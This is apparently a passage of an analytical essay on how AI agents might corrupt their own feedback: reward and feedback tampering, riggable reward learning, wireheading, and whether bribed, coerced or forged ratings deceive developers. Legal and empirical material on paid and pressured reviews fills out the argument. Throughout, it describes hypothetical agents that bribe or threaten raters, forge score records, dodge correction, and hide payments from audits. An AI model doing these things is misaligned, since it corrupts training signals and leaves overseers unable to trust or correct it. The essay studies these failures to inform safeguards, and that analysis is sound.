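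*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticized the looser test used in earlier work for overstating the incentives that shape an agent's policy. A recommender system, for example, might gain from choosing the opinions its users held before they saw any posts, but it can't. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if it can influence that variable. Side effects don't count either. If an agent's long answers always tire the rater but her tiredness doesn't affect the score, the agent has no such incentive on her tiredness.

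The graphical test for this incentive is whether a path runs from the decision through the variable to the reward, as in the rating chain. Such a path can exist without the incentive, since an incorruptible rater may ignore every offer. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent.

The method's diagrams also don't show which of two incentives is stronger, and this matters to anyone who wants to treat all routes alike. A developer with time for only one repair can't tell from a diagram whether bribery or tampering with the file that stores the scores is the more urgent problem.

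### Feedback tampering

An implemented reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. In RLHF, this is the reward model. Everitt and colleagues call it "feedback tampering" when an agent influences how people train or update that program, and they count this as one kind of reward function tampering. In their definition of the wider category, the user assumes that certain conditions will hold and hopes that, under them, the program will come to reward what she intends. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the program by making one of those conditions fail.

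For ratings, the conditions might be that raters see the work as it is, give it the score they think it deserves, and have that score recorded unchanged. Lying to raters about the work then breaks the first condition, bribing or threatening them breaks the second, and forging the record breaks the third. Under the definition, all of these are tampering, regardless of the method the agent used.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's reward is

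R = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal).

The user wants diamonds, not rocks, so the intended values are Θ_diamond = 1 and Θ_rock = −1. The program starts by rewarding rocks, and visiting the user's square corrects it. Two other squares switch the values between 1 and −1 whenever the agent stands on them. An agent that maximizes its observed reward sets both values to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal, it receives a reward of 3, while the intended reward is −1.

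In this example, an agent that walks around the user to avoid the correction is also tampering, so an agent can tamper with feedback without saying or doing anything to the person who gives it. Everitt and colleagues describe one design that would avoid the user even though it has no incentive to rewrite its goal. It evaluates the future by its present reward function and predicts that a corrected version of itself would stop gathering rocks. An assistant that learned to ask only its most generous users for ratings would be doing something similar.

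Everitt and colleagues distinguish kinds of tampering by which part of the reward process the agent affects. Their second main category is tampering with the information the reward function receives, as when an agent tapes a picture over its camera lens. If a reward model learns from a rater's scores, both lying to her and paying her interfere with its training. If her score is itself the reward, a lie about the work resembles the picture over the lens, while a bribe is more like rewriting the function. So how the lie is classified depends on how the developers use her score, not on how the lie affects her mind.

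*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward tampering from reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a reward function that was wrong from the start. If a rater has always given long answers too much credit, an agent that writes them is gaming her ratings, whereas an agent that first persuades her to value length is tampering with them.

### One corruption function for every route

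The corrupt feedback model of Kumar and colleagues goes furthest in merging the routes. At each step t, the agent takes an action and can also send a query K_t to whoever provides feedback, such as a request to rate its last answer. The true feedback is

D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t),

where S_t is the state of the world and δ is the feedback function that the agent's designer has chosen. What the agent observes is

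D̃_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}),

where c is the corruption function. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that c always returns the true feedback unchanged.

The state S includes the rater and whatever affects her answer. In Kumar and colleagues' example of a personal assistant, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to her idealized preferences before any manipulation. The corruption function is the difference between those preferences and what she reports. It depends on her mental state and on biases in the information available to her.

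Suppose the true feedback on some work is 2. The same function can turn it into a 5 in at least three ways:

- After a lie, S_{t+1} contains a rater who thinks the work is excellent.
- After a bribe, S_{t+1} contains a rater who thinks the work deserves a 2 and expects 6 for each star.
- After a change to the record, S_{t+1} contains a rater who gave a 2 and a file that holds a 5.

In each case c(S_{t+1}, K_t, 2) = 5, and the system gets the same encouragement to repeat whatever produced the score.

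The formula is a slightly awkward fit for the lie because it represents corruption only in the feedback function's output, with the inputs intact, whereas a lie usually corrupts what the rater sees. Kumar and colleagues' simulation, REALab, also lets an agent interfere with the inputs.

Experiments in REALab give the view some support. Kumar and colleagues describe three agents in the same simulated room. The first is the agent that moved its reward blocks instead of collecting apples. The second learned by copying demonstrations. It gathered apples, somewhat less well than its demonstrator, and left the blocks alone. The third received advice on the value of each action and chose whichever action scored best at that moment. It gathered apples until it was close enough to a block to raise its score by moving it, then picked the block up.

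All three agents could have tampered in the same way, so the difference between them was how they learned from feedback, as we would expect if the problem lies in the agent's objective. But all the tampering in that room consisted of moving blocks, so the experiment cannot show that an agent that leaves blocks alone would also avoid manipulating a tired or bribable person. Kumar and colleagues accept that a design could pass their test and still fail in the real world, where there are many more ways to tamper.

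### Learning processes that an agent can rig

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Orseau and colleagues (2020) consider agents that learn what to aim for while acting. For example, an assistant might not know at first whether its user wants thorough or brief reports, and find out from her answers. The learning process is riggable if the agent can act to push it toward a goal that suits the agent. The stronger of the paper's two safety properties, uninfluenceability, requires that background facts about the environment entirely determine what the process learns.

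A made-up case shows why rigging is worse than ordinary waste. The user wants thorough reports and will say so if asked. A report scores as follows:

| Report | Score if the goal is thoroughness | Score if the goal is brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 4 | 0 |
| Brief | 0 | 10 |
| Brief, after bribing the user to ask for brevity | −1 | 9 |

The same brief report would score one point higher without the bribe, whichever goal applies. Yet an agent that maximizes its score under whatever goal it ends up learning will pay the bribe. If it asks honestly, it learns that the goal is thoroughness and scores 4, but if it bribes her, it learns that the goal is brevity and scores 9. Armstrong and colleagues prove more generally that an agent may choose to sacrifice reward with certainty, under every possible reward function, to push its learning in a favorable direction.

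The table would be the same if the agent lied to the user about what thorough reports cost, threatened her, or altered her answer after she gave it. The test for rigging is whether the agent's actions can steer what it learns, and it doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. The test also detects influence that involves no deception or pressure, such as choosing to consult the one colleague known to like brief reports.

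### What a merged model leaves out

A developer who discovers that the true feedback was 2 and the observed feedback was 5 knows that something corrupted the rating, but she cannot tell from the corruption function which safeguard failed. If the agent lied, she needs raters who can check the work more thoroughly. If it paid the rater, better checking would not have helped, and she should find out how the agent managed to make the offer. If it changed the record, she should check who has write access to it.

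*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly argues for separating two kinds of failure. The remedy for an agent exploiting a badly specified reward is a better specification, but wireheading, in which the agent manipulates the measurement process, calls for an architecture in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. The paper treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking but uses a separate name because the solutions "differ fundamentally".

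The kind of feedback also affects how exposed a rating is to each route. Kumar and colleagues imagine a supervisor who relies on inaccurate news. Her approval may be badly corrupted, because she approves of things she would reject if she knew better, but her false beliefs would not affect a reward based on her bank balance. A safeguard against false beliefs would therefore make her approval much more reliable but would not improve the bank-balance reward.

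We also can't use the model to determine whether the agent intended any corruption. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback needs. They can measure how much corruption occurs, but random exploration can produce some of it, so they recommend comparing both corruption and performance with those of a baseline agent. That comparison may be enough for testing designs, but determining whether an agent deceived a rater requires knowing what the agent intended.

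A more serious difficulty is telling a corrupted report from a changed preference. A bribed rater gives the same work a 2 again once the payments stop. But a user whom an assistant has drawn into addictive games may keep giving it a 5 and mean it, because her preferences have become easier to satisfy. Kumar and colleagues deliberately model both as corruption. They argue that tampering with the function that produces feedback is equivalent to altering its output at every step if the observed feedback is the same. Their blocks can represent either case, since moving one of the pair distorts the stored value temporarily and moving the other distorts it permanently.

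The two cases may well be equivalent for the agent's learning, but they differ for the user. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), which quotes the passage on coercion from Amodei and colleagues, points out that the user's preferences can change instead of the AI system's. After a bribe, developers can discard the bought scores and ask the user again. After a lasting change in her preferences, she will give the same answer again, and developers can no longer consult the person whose preferences they wanted to satisfy. People also change their minds for good reasons. In the corrupt feedback model, whoever designs the environment specifies the true reward in advance, so there is no need to tell good changes from bad ones.

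### Safeguards that do not depend on a list of routes

Supporters can reply that a developer needs a diagnosis only after something has gone wrong. If an agent gains nothing by improperly influencing its ratings, it doesn't matter which method it would have used. A list of forbidden methods is also a weak defense, because it has to be complete. Kumar and colleagues note that penalizing tampering works only if developers can detect every form of it, and Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most barriers.

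The simplest general safeguard in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is to train a reward function in advance and then keep it fixed. Bribing a rater then accomplishes nothing because her scores no longer affect the reward, but the agent also can't learn from her later corrections. Amodei and colleagues also suggest making an agent indifferent to certain variables, so that it maximizes reward without trying to manipulate human behavior. Path-specific objectives and decoupled approval are later attempts at something similar.

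In another design, which Everitt and colleagues analyze, the agent optimizes the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can still learn about that function from people's actual feedback, but bribes, threats and forged records no longer help it, because they would not have occurred under the safe policy.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, go further and try to remove any incentive for an agent to affect the outside world. Their agent is a variant of AIXI that learns from a human mentor, whom it consults with diminishing probability. They show that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and correctly learns that intervening in the outside world doesn't affect its reward. The second result depends on a formal assumption, which they investigate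 empirically.

The designers of these safeguards need something close to a list of routes beforehand, even though the safeguards don't use one while they operate. Everitt and colleagues' conclusions hold only if the causal diagram contains every relevant arrow. A designer who never thought of bribery might leave out the arrow from the agent to what the rater expects to gain, and would then find no incentive to bribe her. The hypothetical design also assumes that the agent can learn how people would have responded under the safe policy, which requires the causes of their feedback to work the same way in both cases.

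Designers must also decide which influence is proper. They want good work to raise the rating, and usually an honest explanation too if the rater has misunderstood the work. A safeguard that blocked every effect of the agent on the rating would leave the agent nothing to learn from. Armstrong and colleagues encounter this problem when they describe how to make learning uninfluenceable. If the learning process consists of asking a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent" rigorously in advance. For a rater, the definition would have to settle whether a question accompanied by an offer of payment still counts as asking. They add that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers can't rely on fixing the definition later.

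An agent that cannot rig the learning process, and so cannot change what it will learn, may still have a reason to coerce people, because it may benefit from learning sooner. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out more about her preferences. The feedback it extracts could be perfectly accurate, and making the process impossible to rig only removes the gain from forcing her to give false feedback.

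## The view that a bought or forced rating deceives the people who rely on it

On this view, an agent that bribes a rater to give a score of 5 deceives the developer who trains on that score. The developer may not know what the rater thinks of the work or why she gave the score. Someone can hold this view and still agree that nobody misled the rater, because deception requires somebody to have a false belief, but it need not be the rater.

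### Who relies on a rating

Several people may rely on the same score. A developer compares average ratings to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. A company choosing between two AI products may buy the one with the higher published score. If either takes a bribed 5 to mean that the rater thought the work was excellent, they have a false belief about her opinion. If they also trust her judgment, they will probably have a false belief about the work. Their belief about the work could still be true, though, because the rater may have privately judged good work too harshly.

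In much of training, nobody looks at individual scores. They go directly into the reward model, which is software, and it is not obvious that software of this kind can believe anything.

### What a top mark means after bribery

The following example is the author's own. Half of an agent's outputs are good. Honest raters give top marks to 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The agent then starts paying for top marks on its bad work, which raises the share of bad outputs with top marks to 60%. For 1,000 outputs, the numbers are:

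| | Honest ratings | With bribery |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs with a top mark | 450 | 450 |
| Bad outputs with a top mark | 50 | 300 |
| Share of top-marked outputs that are good | 90% | 60% |
| Share of other outputs that are good | 10% | 20% |

A developer who doesn't know about the agent's payments still thinks a top mark means a 90% chance of good work, and the payments have made that belief false. A developer who knows about them can work out that the chance is now 60%. She has no false belief, but she learns much less from the ratings than before. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers provides one bit of information. An honest mark provides about 0.53 bits about whether the output is good, and a mark after bribery provides about 0.09.

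Suppose the developer gains 1 point for using a good output and loses 3 for using a bad one, so an output is worth using only if it has more than a 75% chance of being good. With honest ratings, she uses the 500 top-marked outputs and scores 450 − 150 = 300. If she knows about the bribery, she uses none and scores 0. If she doesn't know, she uses all 750 top-marked outputs and scores 450 − 900 = −450. Losing the information leaves her 300 points worse off, and the false belief leaves her another 450 worse off.

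A careful developer who doesn't suspect bribery may do even worse. She sees the share of outputs with top marks rise from 50% to 75%. If the raters were still honest, this would mean that about 81% of the outputs were now good and that a top mark was right 97.5% of the time. So she concludes that the agent has improved and trusts its top marks more than before, although they are now at their least reliable.

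Many real developers will be unsure whether the agent is paying raters. A developer who thinks there is an even chance of it should put the chance that a top-marked output is good at 72%. That is too high if the payments are real, but it is a reasonable estimate on her evidence, and calling her deceived would be an exaggeration. The third view is strongest for readers who take ratings at face value.

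### Whether a reward model can hold a belief

The appendix to *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey by Park and colleagues, describes two philosophical accounts of what it takes to have beliefs. Both are functionalist, meaning they identify a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. On these accounts, then, a system doesn't need a brain to have beliefs, but it does need suitably complex abilities.

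On the first account, in Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A reward model trained on bribed scores gives poor work high scores, much as a person would if they believed the work was good. But the model has no evident desires, and all it does is output a number.

The second account requires internal representations. Park and colleagues cite Jerry Fodor's three conditions for these states. They must be able to be true or false, they must have causal effects, and everyday generalizations about belief and desire must be largely true of them. A reward model arguably meets the first two, because the ratings it predicts can be wrong and they affect how the language model changes. It is hard to see how it meets the third, since it does not seek anything or plan around what it has learned.

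Park and colleagues make a better case for attributing beliefs and goals to language models, whose answers vary so much that doing so helps to predict them. An AI judge that reads an answer, explains its assessment and acts on it is therefore a more plausible victim of deception than an ordinary reward model.

A reward model trained on bought scores is like a bathroom scale that someone has tampered with. When the scale shows the wrong weight, the person standing on it, not the scale, has the false belief. Similarly, even a developer who never looks at the scores usually believes that training is making the system better at what raters approve of. If the agent has been buying those scores, that belief may be false, so there is still a person whom the bought scores may deceive, as this view requires.

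### Definitions that do not require an intention

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others "as a means to accomplish some outcome other than the truth." Their definition depends on whether a system's behavior regularly promotes something other than accuracy, not on whether the system has a goal of causing false beliefs, or any goals at all.

Whether this covers the bribing agent depends on how we read "as a means". The payment raises the score, and the score raises the reward, whatever the developer thinks, so her false belief is a by-product. But in their appendix, Park and colleagues ask more loosely whether the false beliefs are systematically related to an outcome involved in the system's training. Bribery meets that test, because the more often the agent buys a score, the more often the developer draws the wrong conclusion.

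The 2025 survey *AI Deception* draws on studies of deception among animals for its signaling definition, which seems to fit bought ratings too. A developer who reads a bought 5 forms a false belief and then reinforces the behavior that produced the rating, which benefits the system. But the rater sends the signal, not the AI system. Supporters of the third view have to say that the system sends it through her, much as a person can deceive a bank by paying an appraiser to overvalue a house.

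One complaint about functional definitions like these is that they attribute human psychology to software. Park and colleagues reply that their argument holds even on more skeptical accounts of language models. If a model only plays roles, as Murray Shanahan and colleagues argue, it can still learn to play deceptive ones. If it only predicts the next word, as Emily Bender and colleagues hold, its predictions can still lead people to true or false beliefs.

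The other complaint is that the definitions cover too much. Under the looser reading, an assistant would deceive the developer if its long answers happened to tire raters into giving higher scores, even if none of its behavior was directed at her. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, propose a narrower definition that would exclude this case. They define deception by an AI system as an intentional act that creates a false or misleading impression of the system's goals, capabilities, operations or effects, and that aims to distort a user's understanding, preferences or behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm.

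The definition explains intention in terms of behavior, so it doesn't require a humanlike mind. A system aims at an outcome through an action if it had other actions available, can recognize when the outcome occurs, predicts that the action will bring it about, and benefits from the outcome. An agent that sees only its scores can recognize a 5 but can't tell whether the developer is mistaken, so on this test it may intend to get the 5 without intending to mislead her.

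### Intending the reader's error and merely foreseeing it

A woman turns off her porch light to save electricity, knowing that a neighbor will think the house is empty. On the traditional definition, she has not deceived the neighbor, because she foresaw the false belief but did not aim at it. The question for the third view is whether an agent that bribes a rater also only foresees the false beliefs the rating will cause, or aims at them.

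Sahbane and colleagues test whether an agent intended an outcome by considering whether it would change its behavior if that outcome were guaranteed. If we guarantee that the developer will think the work is excellent but leave the score to the rater, an agent trained only on the score keeps bribing. If we instead guarantee a score of 5, the agent stops bribing, even if the developer knows the work is poor. By this test, it is fairly clear that the agent intended the score and that the developer's error was a side effect.

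The result changes if the agent benefits from what the developer believes. An agent that wants the developer to release it, and knows she will decide by its average rating, pays raters to convince her. It would stop paying if her good opinion were guaranteed. An agent that expects her to discard any scores she discovers it has bought also needs to keep her from finding out. It then has a reason to hide the payments, for example by asking the rater not to mention them, and this concealment is better evidence of deception than the bribe itself.

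Whether the agent meant to mislead makes no difference to someone who has already used the bad outputs, but it matters a lot to someone designing an audit. An agent that doesn't care what the developer believes will leave evidence of its payments in plain view, while one that needs the developer to be wrong has a reason to defeat the audit.

### American law on paid and forced reviews

Park and colleagues suggest asking whether people would consider the same behavior deceptive if a human did it. Consumer law treats a similar practice, businesses paying for five-star reviews, as deceptive.

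In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, adopted a rule on reviews, which is reproduced in its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025). Section 465.4 prohibits a business from giving compensation or other incentives in exchange for reviews "expressing a particular sentiment, whether positive or negative", even if the condition is only implied. A business may still pay for reviews if customers are free to give their own opinion. The rule also applies to star ratings without text, which makes it more relevant to AI training than a rule about written reviews would be.

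The FTC's explanation in the Federal Register (2024) places the deception where the third view does. Several commenters argued that a business should be able to buy positive reviews if it discloses the payment. The FTC disagreed for three reasons:

- An ordinary disclosure reveals the payment but not the requirement to be positive.
- Shoppers who look only at the average star rating will never see it.
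- Some customers will write positive reviews after bad experiences, and no disclosure can cure a false review.

The agency also quoted its earlier guidance on a manufacturer that pays genuine purchasers $20 each for positive reviews. In its view, such reviews are deceptive even if the payment is disclosed, because the manufacturer requires praise rather than just encouraging it.

This goes further than the worked example. A reader who knows that bribery has cut the value of a top mark to 60% is not deceived, and neither is a shopper who understands exactly what the $20 bought. The FTC's first two reasons are consistent with that, because they concern uninformed shoppers. But the prohibition applies even if no shopper was fooled, and it makes no exception for a paid reviewer who would have given 5 stars anyway, so it protects the information in ratings as well as the beliefs of particular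 readers.

A separate provision, Section 465.7(a), prohibits anyone from using physical threats, intimidation, groundless legal threats or certain false public accusations to prevent a review or have it removed. A consumer organization asked the FTC to also cover threats that force people to write positive reviews. The FTC replied that such threats might well be unfair or deceptive, but declined to address them in the rule. It also left out payments for changing or removing reviews.

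| | To obtain a positive review | To remove a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Prohibited by section 465.4 | Not covered by the rule |
| Threat | Not covered by the rule | Prohibited by section 465.7(a) |

The FTC's rule covers a threat that makes a customer replace a posted 2 with a 5, because the 2 disappears. The rule's omissions aren't evidence of a theory of deception, since the FTC limited the rulemaking to practices it had evidence were prevalent, and the general law against unfair or deceptive practices may still apply to the rest. The rule labels both prohibited practices "unfair or deceptive", so its wording doesn't settle whether threatening a reviewer is a kind of deception. But on implied conditions, the FTC agreed with a commenter that when a reviewer feels pressured to express a certain sentiment, "the net result is a deceptive review", regardless of how the pressure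 arose.

A business can also mislead readers without influencing any reviewer, by holding back negative reviews, even if every review it publishes is honest. Section 465.7(b) prohibits a business that does this from presenting the reviews on its site as most or all of those it received.

A business that buys a review misrepresenting the reviewer's experience breaks section 465.2 of the rule if it knew or should have known that the review was false. Section 465.4 has no such condition, so a business can break it by offering payment for praise whether or not it considered the effect on readers. American law therefore does not require that the business intended to mislead readers. But to obtain civil penalties, the heavier sanction, the FTC must show actual knowledge or knowledge that a court can fairly infer.

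### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC sent its first warning letters under the rule in December 2025. Dudukovich (2026) says in *Seeing Stars* that there were ten recipients and that neither their names nor the accusations are public. In the template letter, the FTC threatens penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

The case closest to a bribed rating came in April 2026. According to the FTC, the company behind TruHeight, a supplement sold as a way to make children taller, gave customers free or discounted products in return for five-star reviews. The FTC also alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews in customers' names. The company and its two owners settled, so no court has tested the allegations. The FTC's final order imposed a $4 million judgment, suspended in part once they pay $750,000, and prohibited them from buying reviews that must express a particular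 sentiment.

*FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims* (NutraIngredients, 2026) quotes the FTC's complaint, which alleged that TruHeight offered incentives for reviews "to further induce consumers to purchase" its products. The customers who took the discounts knew about the deal, but the FTC was concerned about the parents who read the reviews.

A second complaint under the rule, in May 2026, accused Premium Home Service of inventing local repair businesses and posting fake five-star reviews for them. This is a simpler deception than buying a review, since there was no real customer whose opinion the company could have bought. Neither case involved threats against reviewers.

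### The European division between misleading and aggressive practices

European law separates deception from pressure. Under Article 5 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2005), the two main kinds of unfair practice are misleading practices (Articles 6 and 7) and aggressive practices (Articles 8 and 9).

A commercial practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise make. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Commercial Practices, Aggressive* distinguishes rules against aggressive practices, which protect consumers' freedom to choose, from rules against misleading practices, which protect the basis on which they choose.

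The distinction suggests that forcing a rater to give a 5 involves two separate wrongs. The agent interferes with the rater's freedom to give the score she thinks right, and it corrupts the basis for the developer's decisions. A genuine bribe mostly involves the second wrong, because the rater could have refused the money and been no worse off. This supports the first view's claim that threats need not deceive the person threatened, and the third view's claim that they can deceive someone else. The distinction doesn't fit ratings exactly, however, because Article 8 concerns the consumer's own decisions about a product. It therefore protects a shopper pressured to buy more clearly than it protects a reviewer pressured to praise.

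### Where the comparison with AI raters breaks down

Under consumer law, regulators can treat a paid rating as deceptive even when the reviewer is a real customer who knows what she is doing. This does not support the claim that a bribe deceives the person who takes it. A shopper reading reviews also differs in important ways from a developer training on ratings.

A company that buys reviews profits only if readers believe them. TruHeight could not have sold more bottles through a five-star review that no parent believed. An AI system in training gets its reward as soon as the rating enters the calculation, even if nobody believes the rating. The intention to deceive, which is easy to find in the commercial case, may therefore be absent in training.

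The American rule also covers only reviews that appear on a website or platform for displaying them. When a trade association asked the FTC to drop this requirement, the agency answered that a review that is submitted but never published "does not in and of itself deceive consumers". Most ratings in AI training are also unpublished. Whether a thumbs-up that goes straight into a training file deceives anyone depends on what the developer later concludes from it.

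Developers can also protect themselves better than shoppers can. In the worked example, a developer could have independent experts check 50 of the top-marked outputs. She should expect about 5 bad ones if the raters are honest and about 20 if the agent is paying them. A parent reading supplement reviews can't run that test. If a developer could easily have checked and didn't, her error is partly her own fault, but the payments are no less deceptive if the agent intended her to be wrong.

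Consumer law holds businesses responsible, so if an assistant offered its users favors for five-star ratings, any claim would presumably be against the company that runs it. That company may also be the developer whom the ratings misled. American regulators have not settled how far AI companies are responsible for their systems' effects on reviews. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generates customer reviews, after alleging that subscribers could use it to produce false ones. According to Mondaq, the agency set that order aside in December 2025, in line with the Trump administration's AI policy.

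## Can ratings change while the rater's opinion stays the same?

Bribing a rater differs from deceiving one only if the rater can think the work deserves a 2, report a 5, and still think afterwards that it deserves a 2. Psychologists call this compliance without private acceptance. If people usually came to believe the scores they gave, a bribed rater would also end up with a false opinion of the work, and there would be much less reason to treat bribery and deception separately.

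Researchers can't observe an opinion directly, but they can ask the same person again in confidence, or control what she sees so closely that a change in her score must come from something other than her opinion. The most useful studies do one or the other, and they cover people who rated freelancers, online sellers, teachers and computer tutors.

### Public praise for workers whom employers would not rehire

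*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studies an online labor market where employers hire freelancers for programming, design, data entry and similar work. When a contract ends, the employer gives the freelancer a public score from 1 to 5 stars. In April 2013, the platform also began asking employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again for a similar project, and told them that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see the answer. The platform therefore collected a public and a private judgment of the same work from the same person.

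| Private answer: hire again? | Share of employers | Gave 4 stars or more in public | Gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28.4% | 15.7% |

More than a quarter of the employers who privately ruled out hiring the freelancer again gave 4 stars or more in public. Almost no employers were satisfied in private but harsh in public. Careless clicking would have produced mismatches in both directions, so it can't explain the gap.

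The two questions are not identical, though, since an employer might admire a freelancer's work and still want someone with different skills next time. But from June 2014, employers gave their private answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and over the following months the private average fell while the public average for the same contracts rose. The difference in wording could explain a constant gap, but not easily a growing one.

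These employers weren't being bribed, and the freelancers couldn't retaliate with a bad rating, because the platform hid each side's public rating until both had rated or 14 days had passed. A freelancer could still complain or refuse to work for the employer again. In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

Filippas and colleagues model the employer's choice with a simple rule. After bad work, she gives a good score anyway if

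h ≤ c · L,

where h is what she gains from telling the truth, L is the future pay that the freelancer loses through a bad score, and c is the share of that loss that comes back to her. It may come back as an angry message or as guilt. The rule has the same form as the threshold for giving in to a threat, with a complaint or a bad conscience in place of the penalty.

A change in March 2015 helped to separate the effect of employers' fear from that of their guilt. The platform began to publish an average of each freelancer's private scores, updating it only after five new scores had arrived so that freelancers could not tell who had given which. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, but a low score could now lose a freelancer work, and private scores began to rise.

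Filippas and colleagues tested whether employers had simply become happier with the work. They trained a model to predict the private score from the employer's written comments. After the change, the predicted scores hardly moved while the actual scores climbed, and the average gap between them widened by 0.13 points, about 8% of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but it grew month by month and also appeared when the researchers compared ratings from the same employer. In a later version of the paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) argue that the pattern suggests employers were reluctant to harm the worker, since fear of retaliation alone would not have changed the scores.

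The meaning of a star also changed over longer periods. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The share of freelancers with a perfect 5 rose from 33% to 85% in six years, and the researchers attribute more than half of the rise in average scores to lower standards. An analyst relying on data from 2008 might therefore misread an employer's rating from 2015, even if she used stars the same way as her peers.

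### Retaliation on eBay

Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating immediately, so a seller could see a complaint and retaliate by rating the buyer negatively. A buyer with a bad experience had to decide whether reporting it was worth the risk to her own record.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. When both sides left problematic feedback, the seller went second in more than 85% of cases. Half of the sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own did so within 0.77 days, while sellers who gave a negative rating after receiving a positive one typically took about three days.

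Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left feedback, but an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. Bolton and colleagues argue that many dissatisfied buyers stayed silent or waited for the seller to rate first. They cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions, far more than the published ratings suggested.

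Sellers also used the system to reward buyers. After a smooth sale, a seller would often write that he had left positive feedback and ask for some in return, or promise to leave it once the buyer had. Sellers rated 87.4% of the buyers who had already rated them and 51.4% of those who hadn't. A seller who made his own rating depend on praise was offering a small bribe. Bolton and colleagues point out that trading feedback also did some good, because it got satisfactory sales onto the record.

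Sales records don't show what a buyer who left no feedback thought, so the researchers ran a laboratory market with 192 students over 60 rounds. In each round, three students bid for an item and a fourth sold it. After the auction, the seller chose the item's quality, from 0 to 100%, and the buyer learned exactly what she had received. Her payment went through automatically, so the seller had nothing to complain about, and any negative rating of a buyer was retaliation.

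Different groups of students played under different feedback rules:

- Under the open rule, modeled on eBay's, a trader could see the other side's rating and then respond.
- Under the blind rule, both sides rated without seeing the other's rating.
- Under the third rule, buyers gave an open rating and then a detailed one on a five-point scale, which the seller saw only as part of an average.

Among buyers who left a rating for items of the same quality and price, the rating was about 8 percentage points more likely to be neutral or negative under either alternative than under the open rule. Most of the difference came from items of middling to good quality, between 40% and 99%. Very poor items received negative ratings under every rule. A threat seems to matter most when the rater has a moderate complaint that she is willing to drop.

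This is strong evidence that ratings can change while opinions stay the same, because buyers had the same information about the item under every rule. However, the study did not collect buyers' confidential opinions, and the blind rule reduced the share of buyers who left a rating from about 80% to 68%, so the two sets of ratings came from somewhat different buyers.

### The same buyer's open and anonymous ratings

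In 2007, eBay adopted a version of the third rule. It kept the open ratings and let buyers add up to four detailed ones, for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping time and shipping charges. Sellers saw only the averages of the detailed ratings, and only after at least ten ratings. Researchers could now compare a buyer's open rating of a purchase with the same buyer's detailed ratings, which the seller could not see individually.

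About 15% of the buyers whose detailed ratings averaged 1, the lowest possible, had left a positive open rating for the same purchase, as had 30% of those whose ratings averaged 2. These buyers had reason to be cautious. When a buyer with an average of 1 left a negative open rating, the seller retaliated 46.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the open rating was positive.

These buyers were few, since averages of 1 or 2 made up slightly less than 2% of the total. The detailed questions also covered only some aspects of a sale, and a buyer could be annoyed about the shipping and still like what she bought. Bolton and colleagues therefore claim only that hiding a bad opinion plausibly explains part of the pattern. Together with the laboratory results, this is enough to show that fear of a bad rating led some people to report opinions they didn't hold.

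But removing the threat does not always lower the average score. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched from open to blind ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings of each other fell from 0.62 to 0.21, as one would expect if they had been reacting to each other's ratings. Average scores did not change significantly, so a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the old rule had done no harm.

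### Paying buyers for feedback

*A Dollar for Your Thoughts* (Cabral and Li, 2012), the best-known field experiment on payment, tested a rebate that was milder than a bribe because buyers could earn it whether they praised the seller or complained. Cabral and Li sold new USB drives on eBay through two accounts of their own. Some listings offered no rebate, and others offered $1 or $2 for honest feedback.

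When the drives arrived promptly, every buyer who left feedback made it positive, so rebates could not improve the ratings. They did increase the share of buyers who left feedback, from 76% with no rebate to 79% with $1 and 93% with $2. Cabral and Li then created some dissatisfied customers by shipping drives two weeks late.

| Rebate for feedback | Late deliveries | Buyers who left feedback | Positive | Neutral or negative |
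|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| $1 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| $2 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

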